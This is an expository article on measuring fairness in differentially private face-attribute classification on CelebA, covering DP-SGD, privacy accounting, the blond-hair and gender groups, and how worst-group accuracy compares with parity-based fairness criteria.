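# Measuring fairness in private face attribute classification: CelebA's hair-colour and gender groups and worst-group accuracy

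## Background: face attributes, CelebA and private training

Face attribute classification is the task of deciding from a photograph whether a face has a trait such as blond hair, eyeglasses or a smile. The standard public dataset is CelebA, which has about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Researchers also use CelebA to study fairness, because a classifier with high average accuracy can still do badly on a small group of images, which in the best-known test is the images of blond men.

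Face classifiers raise privacy concerns because a trained model can retain details of its training photographs. Differential privacy, the main formal protection, limits how much any one training record can influence the finished model, which usually lowers its accuracy. Researchers have often used CelebA to study whether private training reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

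Face recognition is a different task, which involves identifying a person or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A recognition system should ignore whatever changes between photographs of one person, such as expression or a hat, while an attribute classifier may have to detect those changes. The two tasks still overlap. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, the paper that introduced CelebA, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) first trained a network to tell about eight thousand people apart, without using attribute labels. Some of its units responded to gender and others to race. A face network can therefore learn to detect gender without being trained to do so, which matters when gender correlates with the attribute of interest.

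### The CelebA dataset

CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the web page of MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that distributes it. The photographs come from the internet, and the laboratory permits only non-commercial research. A professional labelling company marked every image with five landmark points (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) and 40 attributes, for a total of just over eight million attribute labels.

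The machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes a version of CelebA whose attributes range from the fairly factual ("Eyeglasses", "Wearing_Hat") to matters of opinion ("Attractive", "Big_Nose"). Hair colour has four fields, for black, blond, brown and grey. Gender is a single field, "Male", and researchers read a "no" as female. Combining "Blond_Hair" with "Male" gives the four groups of the fairness test.

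The official split assigns 162,770 images to training, 19,867 to validation (for choosing settings) and 19,962 to testing. Liu and colleagues divided the data by person, with roughly eight thousand people in the training set and one thousand in each of the others. *Improving Facial Attribute Prediction using Semantic Segmentation* (2017) also describes the splits as having no identities in common. A model therefore cannot score well on the test images by remembering a particular celebrity's hair colour.

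Average accuracy on some attributes was high from the start. Liu and colleagues' system reached 95% on blond hair and 98% on gender, compared with 87% averaged over all 40 attributes and only 66% on "Oval_Face". Each figure pools all the test images, so accuracy on a small group could be much lower without noticeably changing the result.

### Standard training

A classifier here is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written $\theta$. It takes an image $x$ and computes a score $f(x;\theta)$, which a fixed formula turns into a probability that the answer is "yes":

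$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x;\theta)}}$$

The loss is a penalty for a poor prediction. With the label $y$ equal to 1 for blond and 0 for not blond, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

For a blond person, a prediction of $p=0.9$ costs about 0.1 and a prediction of $p=0.1$ costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so training moves them the opposite way. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of images, takes a small step, and repeats this thousands of times. Standard training uses SGD to minimise the average loss over all training images, with equal weight on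 each image regardless of its group.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two hypothetical training runs, one on a dataset that includes a given record and one on the same dataset without it. If both would produce nearly the same distribution of models, someone who inspects the model can learn little about whether the record was included. Training has to be random for this comparison, since otherwise each dataset would produce exactly one model.

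Formally, a randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome. At $\varepsilon=0$ the factor is 1, and the model cannot depend on the data. At $\varepsilon=1$ it is about 2.7, at $\varepsilon=8$ about 3,000 and at $\varepsilon=10$ about 22,000. These factors bound the worst case, in which an attacker already knows every other record.

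Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) offer a more concrete reading in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. Suppose an attacker knows that one of several equally likely candidates was in the training data and wants to identify which one. At $\varepsilon=8$, the attacker cannot succeed more than half the time unless outside knowledge has already narrowed the list to fewer than 18 candidates.

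How small $\varepsilon$ should be is partly a matter of convention. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google researchers, describes $\varepsilon\le 1$ as a strong guarantee and $\varepsilon\le 10$ as reasonable for many applications. It does not accept a guarantee with $\varepsilon>10$ on its own as evidence that a model protects its data.

Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case the formula allows, each record has probability $\delta$ of being fully exposed, so the expected number of exposed records is $\delta$ times the size of the dataset. The usual advice is to keep $\delta$ well below one divided by that size. For CelebA's training images, that limit is about six in a million. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained private generators of face images on CelebA, setting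 $\delta$ at one in a million and comparing $\varepsilon=10$ with $\varepsilon=1$.

Some authors form the second dataset by replacing a record in the first, instead of adding or removing one. The resulting guarantee is roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon, so epsilons from different papers are not always comparable.

### One step of DP-SGD

The usual private training method is DP-SGD, a modification of SGD that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed for neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Let $N$ be the number of training images and $B$ the intended batch size. One step goes as follows.

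1. Sample a batch. Each image enters independently with probability $q=B/N$, so the actual size of the batch varies a little.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every image in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length (norm) $C$. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
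5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by $B$ and move the parameters against the result, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets.

In one line, with $\mathcal{B}_t$ for the batch at step $t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\frac{g_i}{\max\!\left(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C\right)}+\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\sigma^2C^2I\right)\right)$$

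Without clipping, a single unusual image could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. With clipping, adding or removing one image shifts the sum of gradients by at most $C$. The noise is scaled to $\sigma$ times this limit, so epsilon depends on $\sigma$ and not on $C$. Each image's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are summed. Ordinary training sometimes clips the averaged gradient for stability, but this does not limit one image's share of it. Clipping and noise may affect some groups more than others, since images that the model gets wrong tend to have longer gradients, which clipping shortens more.

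DP-SGD also rules out some ordinary design choices. Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and Berrada and colleagues describe it as incompatible with DP-SGD. A private model and its non-private counterpart may therefore differ in architecture as well as in clipping and noise, unless the experimenters matched their architectures.

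### Adding up the privacy cost

Each noisy step reveals a little, and training takes thousands of steps. Privacy accounting combines the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps into one total epsilon for a chosen delta. The simplest method adds up the epsilons of the individual steps, which gives a valid but very loose bound. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under the two datasets). For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, their accountant gives $\varepsilon\approx1.26$, while the best general theorem available before it gives 9.34 for the same run. A reported epsilon is thus an upper bound on the leak, and a better analysis may lower it without any change to the training.

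Sampling matters because an image that is absent from a batch cannot influence that step, and the attacker does not know which images were present. If a step is $\varepsilon$-private with respect to its batch, it is about $q\varepsilon$-private with respect to the whole dataset, provided $\varepsilon$ is small. With 1% sampling, a per-step epsilon of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.001. Over $T$ steps the total grows approximately as

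$$\varepsilon \;\propto\; \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N},$$

a rule of thumb that Berrada and colleagues give. Four times as many steps double epsilon, and twice as much data at the same batch size halves it.

The noise in step 5 has the same size however many images are in the sum, so it obscures more of the signal in a small batch. Ponomareva and colleagues advise that larger batches are usually the more efficient way to get accuracy at a given epsilon, although the formula might suggest using tiny ones. Archbold and colleagues, for instance, used batches of 8,192 images for 150 passes over the data.

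Many reported epsilon values are calculated for a sampling method that the training did not use. The calculation assumes independent random sampling, but most training software shuffles the data and works through it in fixed-size batches. Ponomareva and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many papers, starting with the experiments of Abadi and colleagues, had shuffled the data but reported the epsilon for sampling. The known guarantees for shuffling were weaker, and whether they could be improved to match those for sampling was an open question at the time.

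### What "private" covers

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and nothing done to the model afterwards can weaken it unless the training data is used again. The model can still learn general patterns, so a private classifier can correctly label someone from the training set as blond in a new photograph. The guarantee does not control who handles the photographs during training, which depends on security and access rules. It also does not ensure any level of accuracy, either overall or for any group.

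The largest gap concerns pre-training. Private training from scratch is hard, so many researchers start from a model already trained on public images and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday objects in 1,000 classes, the best private accuracy without pre-training was about 39% at $\varepsilon=8$. Pre-training on four billion web images raised it to 86.8%, even at the much stricter $\varepsilon=1$.

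The epsilon in such a result applies only to the fine-tuning images. Tramèr and colleagues write that the pre-training images get "absolutely no privacy". They object to advertising these models as private when people may consider some of their publicly accessible pictures sensitive. Archbold and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pre-training on 100,000 computer-rendered faces.

CelebA raises a milder version of the same doubt because its photographs are already public. Training on them privately tests methods meant for sensitive data but protects little private information. Tramèr and colleagues make this complaint about private-learning benchmarks in general, and add that a benchmark too similar to the pre-training data will make the method look better than it is.

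### Images and people

The privacy guarantees above protect one record, but the definition of a record can vary. Abadi and colleagues defined it as one image with its label, as does most academic work on private training. This choice matters for CelebA because the dataset has about 20 images per person on average, with individual counts ranging from 1 to 35, according to *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2025). If one of an actor's 20 images is removed, the model may still learn the same information from the other 19.

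A standard result called group privacy converts a per-image guarantee into a per-person one. If a person has $k$ images, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ per image implies

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

for the person. Ponomareva and colleagues work through the case of 20 examples each, where $\varepsilon=2$ becomes 40. The effect on delta is worse. Take the setting $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$ per image, a respectable guarantee on its face. For a person with 20 images the formula gives an epsilon of 20 and a "probability" of failure of nearly 10,000, and any delta of 1 or more promises nothing. The conversion is a worst-case bound, so it does not follow that such a model exposes anyone. It does mean that the published pair of numbers, put through this formula, yields no guarantee for the person. The labels "strong" and "reasonable" for epsilons up to 1 and up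 to 10 do not carry over either, because Ponomareva and colleagues attach them to guarantees per person, or to data in which each person contributes a single example.

According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the core promise of differential privacy is that the result should be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. To provide this protection on CelebA, a developer could cap the number of images per person, or combine the gradients from each person's images into one and clip it. Both methods need identity labels, which MMLAB releases on request and TensorFlow's version now includes. Both also reduce accuracy. A cap discards data, and combining gradients reduces the number of training records from 162,770 images to about 8,000 people. By the rule of thumb above, with the same noise and the same number of records in each batch,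 epsilon would be about 20 times as large.

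## The four groups defined by hair colour and gender

CelebA has attribute labels but no groups, so researchers comparing accuracy between groups must build them from the labels. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the grouping by hair colour and gender in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They were studying group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest average loss. To test it, they needed datasets on which standard training reaches high average accuracy but fails on particular kinds of example.

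They define groups using a target $y$ and a second attribute $a$ that correlates with it in the training data. Each pair of values $(a,y)$ forms one group, so there are $|\mathcal{A}|\times|\mathcal{Y}|$ groups. For CelebA they chose "Blond_Hair" as the target and "Male" as the second attribute, which gives four groups. Group DRO requires the group of every training image, but the classifier receives only the photograph. At test time, the gender labels are used only to sort the images for scoring. Later work on private training adopted the same groups, and *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also names blond men as the worst-performing group.

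Sagawa and colleagues applied the recipe to two other datasets. They made one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Because they controlled the pasting, they could split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. With CelebA, they could not produce more photographs of blond men, so they kept the official split, in which the test set is about as lopsided as the training set.

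### How large the groups are

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of images in every group and split:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

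Images of blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, a figure that *Gradient Starvation* (2020) and other papers quote. They make up 5.7% of the 24,267 images of blond people and 2.0% of the 68,261 images of men. Blond hair appears in 24.2% of the images of women. A classifier that misclassified every blond man in the test set and no one else would still be 99.1% accurate overall.

Non-blond women are 44% of CelebA's training set and 49% of its test set. With nearly 20,000 test images, a random shuffle of images would almost never produce a gap this large. The division by person explains the gap better, because it puts all of a celebrity's photographs in the same split. Chakraborty and colleagues instead suppose that the splits are random, since the group proportions look similar.

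### Whether gender is a spurious attribute

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable that influences both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and how bright the night is, which both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and could help with prediction.

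Machine-learning papers use the term "spurious correlation" more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 of them in a first round of coding and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, describe spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives a formal definition that requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes core features, which cause the label, from spurious features, which accompany it only because some groups are larger than others.

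For the CelebA test, an exact definition needs two conditions. Let $c$ stand for the features that settle the correct label, here the visible hair. The attribute $a$ is spuriously correlated with the target $y$ if

$$P(y\mid a)\neq P(y)\quad\text{for some value of } a,\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(y\mid c,a)=P(y\mid c).$$

In words, the attribute carries information about the target in the training data, but adds none once the defining features are known.

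Gender clearly meets the condition of correlation, since 24.2% of women are blond compared with 2.0% of men. Gender therefore does help predict the label, and the survey's term "non-predictive" fits only if it means that gender does not determine the label. Gender also adds no information once the hair is known, at least if the labels are right. If a blond woman's face in a photograph were replaced with a man's and the hair left unchanged, the correct label would still be "blond".

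The strict statistical definition is harder to apply. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which a hidden variable, mainly the way the sample was selected, links the spurious feature to the core one. Selection probably plays a part in CelebA, which is a collection of celebrity photographs. But gender may also influence hair colour directly, for instance if custom leads more women than men to dye their hair blond. The correlation would then be partly causal, and so not wholly spurious under the strict definition. Gender would still be no more relevant to identifying hair colour in a photograph, so the two-condition definition suits the task better.

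Bell and Wang sort the looser meanings of "spurious" into four kinds of judgement about a correlation: whether it is relevant to the task, holds on unseen data, resembles what a person would use, and avoids harm. Gender is not relevant to classifying hair colour, and a person asked about hair colour would normally look at the hair. Whether relying on gender does harm depends on the application. The correlation does hold on unseen data if that data is CelebA's own test set, where 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues write, in a caption that covers all their datasets, that the training correlation does not hold at test time. This is true of Waterbirds, where they removed the correlation, but not of CelebA as a whole. In CelebA it fails only within particular groups, so those groups have to be scored separately.

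### Why a classifier would use gender

A model that uses gender can gain accuracy on data like its training data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that a regression setting has a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and lowering the test loss. The benefit is less obvious in CelebA, because gender alone does not improve accuracy. Most women in the dataset, like most men, are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is right for 85.1% of training images.

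Gender helps when the hair is ambiguous, as with light brown hair or a badly lit photograph. Suppose that what is visible of the hair is $L$ times as likely for a blond person as for a non-blond one, and that $L$ does not depend on gender. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid \text{hair},a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid \text{hair},a)} = L\times\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid a)}.$$

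For a woman the last fraction is 22,880/71,629, or about 0.32, so "blond" becomes the better guess once $L$ exceeds 3.1. For a man it is 1,387/66,874, or about 0.02, so $L$ has to exceed 48. A classifier that minimizes average error therefore needs about 15 times as much evidence to label a man blond as to label a woman blond. It misclassifies blond men whose hair falls between the two thresholds, though it would label a woman with identical hair blond.

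This calculation is idealised. Men's hair is often shorter, for example, which may make its colour harder to judge, and a real network only approximates the best possible rule. Still, the calculation shows that minimising the average loss on these proportions favours poor accuracy on blond men, even when the training procedure has no defect.

### What "not blond" contains

The label "not blond" covers every image that annotators did not mark as blond, whether the person has black, brown or grey hair, is bald, or wears a hat that hides their hair. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless call this class "dark", and *Gradient Starvation* describes the task as "blond vs dark hair". Chakraborty and colleagues write "not blonde".

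A model that only told light hair from dark would misclassify people with white or light grey hair, whose correct label is "not blond", although the name "dark" suggests that this distinction is enough. Because the non-blond groups mix hair colours, high accuracy on non-blond men could also hide low accuracy on grey-haired men, who have no group of their own. Label errors are a separate problem.

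### Several tests named "CelebA"

Papers that report hair-colour results on CelebA do not always use the official split. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses two other versions. Its main experiments follow Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues in making the two training classes equal in size, by keeping every blond image and discarding more than four fifths of the non-blond ones. The validation and test sets are unchanged.

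They also built a smaller version, CelebA\*. They wanted two small groups, blond men and non-blond women, where the original has only one, and less data to process with a large image encoder. Non-blond women are the largest group in the official split but make up just 1% of CelebA\*'s training images. The rows on gender and hair evidence below come from applying the calculation above to the training counts.

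| | Official split | Class-balanced | CelebA\* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women (training) | 71,629 | 12,426 | 100 |
| Non-blond men (training) | 66,874 | 11,841 | 5,000 |
| Blond women (training) | 22,880 | 22,880 | 5,000 |
| Blond men (training) | 1,387 | 1,387 | 100 |
| All training images | 162,770 | 48,534 | 10,200 |
| Best training accuracy from gender alone | 85.1% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
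| $L$ needed to label a woman blond | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| $L$ needed to label a man blond | 48 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Blond men among test images | 180 of 19,962 | 180 of 19,962 | 100 of 400 |

Other versions define the groups differently. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) uses hair colour, coded as black, blond or brown, to define the groups, and its classifier predicts hair colour together with 23 other physical characteristics. The study measures whether a model exaggerates correlations in its training data, and it has no score for blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' published code also lets users choose a different second attribute for CelebA.

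The groups used in training can differ from those used in scoring. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues pretended not to know that gender was the relevant attribute. They gave group DRO labels for wearing lipstick instead of gender, and added eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face as distractions. Combined with hair colour, these attributes made 64 training groups, but the model was still scored on the original four. The model's accuracy on the worst of those four was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the gender labels. Researchers have since used a different test that divides CelebA into thousands of subpopulations.

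### Why the scores are not comparable

Under the idealised rule, class balancing lowers the evidence threshold for labelling a man blond from 48 to 8.5. Accuracy on blond men should therefore rise even if the training method stays the same, but some non-blond people will be wrongly labelled blond as a result. Balancing the classes does not remove the correlation with gender, because the ratio between the thresholds for men and women hardly changes. It also makes gender alone a better predictor of hair colour, since most women in the balanced training set are blond and most men are not.

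In CelebA\*, gender alone correctly predicts hair colour for 98% of training images. The threshold for classifying a woman as blond is so low that non-blond women and blond men are equally at risk of being misclassified, and either group could have the lowest accuracy. A worst-group score on CelebA\* may therefore measure accuracy for a different group than a score on the official split.

Average accuracy also depends on the proportions of the groups in the test set. On CelebA\*, where the four test groups are equal in size, Yazdan Parast and colleagues report an average of 74.5% for standard training of a simple classifier on top of the image encoder. Always answering "not blond" scores 50% on that test set. It scores 86.7% on the official test set, where an average of 74.5% would therefore be poor.

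Published tables sometimes mix the versions. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 89.2% on the worst group for their own method and list group DRO at 88.9%. The group DRO entry exactly matches Sagawa and colleagues' result on the official split, including the 2.3-point margin, so it very probably comes from a model trained on more than three times as many images as their own. The margins aren't comparable either, because Sagawa and colleagues calculated theirs from the number of test images, whereas the later table presents all its margins as variation over three training runs. The 0.3-point difference between the two entries is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

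The choice of version also affects the privacy guarantee in private training. By the earlier rule of thumb, with the same batch size, noise and number of steps, epsilon would be about 3.4 times as large on the class-balanced training set as on the official one, and about 16 times as large on CelebA\*. Keeping epsilon fixed would require more noise or fewer steps, and either change could alter each group's accuracy.

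## What worst-group accuracy measures

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, define it as the minimum of a model's accuracies across all groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ test images, and image $i$ has the correct label $y_i$ and the predicted label $\hat y_i$, then

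$$\mathrm{Acc}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Every group has the same standing in the minimum, whether it contains 180 images or 9,767.

In the CelebA test the target is part of each group's definition, so all the images in a group have the same correct answer. Accuracy on blond men is simply the share of blond men whom the classifier calls blond. Statisticians call this a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that a classifier labels positive. Accuracy on non-blond men is likewise a true-negative rate (TNR). The score is therefore the lowest of four rates, two for each gender:

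$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min\{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}},\ \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}},\ \mathrm{TNR}_{\text{women}},\ \mathrm{TNR}_{\text{men}}\}.$$

A classifier cannot score well by favouring one answer. If it labels everyone blond, both true-positive rates are 100%, but both true-negative rates are zero, so the score is also zero.

### A worked example

The table applies the accuracies of an invented classifier to the real test counts.

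| | Test images | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 95% | 9,279 |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99% | 7,460 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 85% | 2,108 |
| Blond men | 180 | 45% | 81 |
| All women | 12,247 | 93.0% | 11,387 |
| All men | 7,715 | 97.7% | 7,541 |
| Everyone | 19,962 | 94.8% | 18,928 |

Someone who grouped the images by gender alone would conclude that the classifier serves men better than women, by almost five points. Yet it misclassifies more than half of the blond men. They hardly affect the figure for men, because accuracy on men is a weighted average in which they have very little weight:

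$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{men}}=0.977\,\mathrm{TNR}_{\text{men}}+0.023\,\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}.$$

A classifier that never labelled a man blond would also score 97.7% on men. The invented classifier correctly labels 81 blond men but wrongly labels 75 other men blond, so it gets only six more images right.

Real models show the same pattern. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on CelebA, varying the training time and the strength of the penalty on large parameter values. Average test accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.8%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 47.8%. The model with the highest average accuracy scored 37.8% on its worst group.

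Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained ordinary classifiers for 32 CelebA attributes on 10,000 images. The lowest group accuracy averaged 85.7% when groups were based on gender alone and 62.2% when they were based on both gender and the target attribute. They chose the best point in training separately for each grouping, so the averages come from different versions of the models and their difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the grouping.

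### How it differs from other fairness criteria

Most fairness criteria compare groups defined by a sensitive attribute alone, here gender. They require some rate to be equal for women and men but don't specify how high it should be. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) lists measures based on the worst-off group separately from these. The invented classifiers below show how differently the two kinds of measure can rate the same classifier. The last column covers the four criteria defined in the next paragraphs.

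| Classifier | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Worst group | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | All except demographic parity |
| Always "not blond" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Equally poor on all blond people | 95% | 99% | 45% | 45% | 45% | Equal opportunity |
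| Never calls a man blond | 97.7% | 100% | 97.7% | 0% | 0% | Accuracy parity |

Demographic parity requires the classifier to call the same proportion of women and men blond:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{woman})=P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{man}).$$

A perfect classifier violates demographic parity on CelebA, because 20.2% of the women in the test set and 2.3% of the men are blond. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object more generally that demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor when the target is correlated with the sensitive attribute.

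Given the test counts, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity on this test set can have a worst-group accuracy above about 84.8%. To reach an accuracy of at least $s$ on every group, a classifier has to call at least a fraction $0.202s$ of the women blond. It can call at most $0.023+0.977(1-s)$ of the men blond, if it recognises every blond man and misclassifies as many of the others as $s$ allows. These two proportions can be equal, as demographic parity requires, only if $s$ is at most about 0.848.

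Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. The classifier in the worked example misses this by 40 points, with a rate of 85% for blond women and 45% for blond men. If its accuracy on blond women fell to 45%, it would satisfy equal opportunity, and its worst-group accuracy would still be 45%. The criterion also depends on which answer counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues had in mind an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or gaining admission to a college, and being blond is not one. If "not blond" were the positive answer, the same classifier would miss equal opportunity by only 4 points.

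Equalized odds, from the same paper, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates between the genders. It uses the same information as worst-group accuracy, since a false-positive rate is one minus a true-negative rate. But it compares each rate between the genders, whereas worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four true-positive and true-negative rates. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, so they look for the most accurate predictor that meets the criterion.

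*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) defines accuracy parity as equal error rates for women and men. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) points out that this criterion, unlike demographic parity, allows a perfect classifier. Accuracy parity also allows a classifier that misses every blond man, as long as its accuracy is 97.7% for both women and men.

A high worst-group accuracy does guarantee that several of these criteria nearly hold. If the score is $s$, every group's accuracy lies between $s$ and 1, so no two groups can differ by more than $1-s$. At a score of 95%, women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points in true-positive rate, false-positive rate and overall accuracy. Small differences do not guarantee a high score, because all the groups can have similarly low accuracy.

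This guarantee does not cover precision, the share of people classified as blond who are blond. A classifier that was right on 95% of every group would have a precision of 83% for women but only 31% for men. Non-blond men outnumber blond men by more than 40 to one in the test set, so a 5% error rate on them produces more false positives than there are blond men.

Predictive parity requires precision to be equal across groups. In *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) measured it for 26 CelebA attributes by adding up how far each gender's precision was from the overall precision. Their ordinary blond-hair classifier had an accuracy of 95.9% and a disparity of 0.119. Setting a separate decision threshold for each gender reduced the disparity to 0.028 and left accuracy at 95.8%. Such an adjustment can lower worst-group accuracy. If precision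 is lower for men, one way to increase it is to raise the threshold for classifying a man as blond, but the classifier will then miss more blond men.

### Gap measures in studies of private training

Researchers often study whether private training harms some groups more than others, and a gap in accuracy seems a natural measure. The simplest is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, $\max_g\mathrm{Acc}_g-\min_g\mathrm{Acc}_g$. Another is a minority group's accuracy minus overall accuracy, which is negative when the group does worse than average.

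Either gap describes one model. To find the effect of privacy, researchers have to compare a private model with a standard one. The privacy cost for a group is

$$c_g=\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{standard}}-\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{private}},$$

and privacy has a disparate impact if $c_g$ is larger for some groups than for others. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) compares each group's cost with that of the whole population. In one of its experiments, accuracy fell by 7 points on the well-represented classes and by 68 points on the underrepresented one.

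Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used accuracy parity as their standard. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they cut the training examples of the digit 8 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model was right on 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With it, the figures were 77% and 98%. The gap grew from 2 points to 21, almost entirely because accuracy on the 8s fell, so the gap and worst-group accuracy both reflect the harm to the 8s.

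They can also point in opposite directions. Suppose that private training changed the classifier from the worked example as follows.

| | Standard | Private |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 95% | 88% |
| Non-blond men | 99% | 84% |
| Blond women | 85% | 60% |
| Blond men | 45% | 40% |
| Everyone | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Largest difference between groups | 54 points | 48 points |
| Blond men minus everyone | −49.8 points | −42.6 points |
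| Blond women minus blond men | 40 points | 20 points |

The private model is less accurate for every group, but all the gaps shrink. Accuracy falls by 5 points for blond men and 12 points for the population as a whole, so a study that reported only the drop for blond men relative to the population's could conclude that privacy had favoured them. Worst-group accuracy falls from 45% to 40%.

Zietlow and colleagues found this on CelebA, though they studied methods meant to improve fairness, not private training. On average over 13 attributes, the published methods they tested reduced the gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds but also lowered accuracy for both genders. A gap can also mislead in the other direction. When they added computer-generated faces to the training data, average accuracy over 32 attributes rose slightly, as did accuracy for the worse-served gender, but the equal-opportunity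 gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

A third gap measure is the difference in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For men, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen blond man a higher score than a randomly chosen non-blond man:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{men}}=P\big(f(x)>f(x')\mid x\text{ a blond man},\ x'\text{ a non-blond man}\big),$$

with ties counting as half. The AUC for women has the same form, and the gap is the difference between the two. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes equality of AUC among its criteria.

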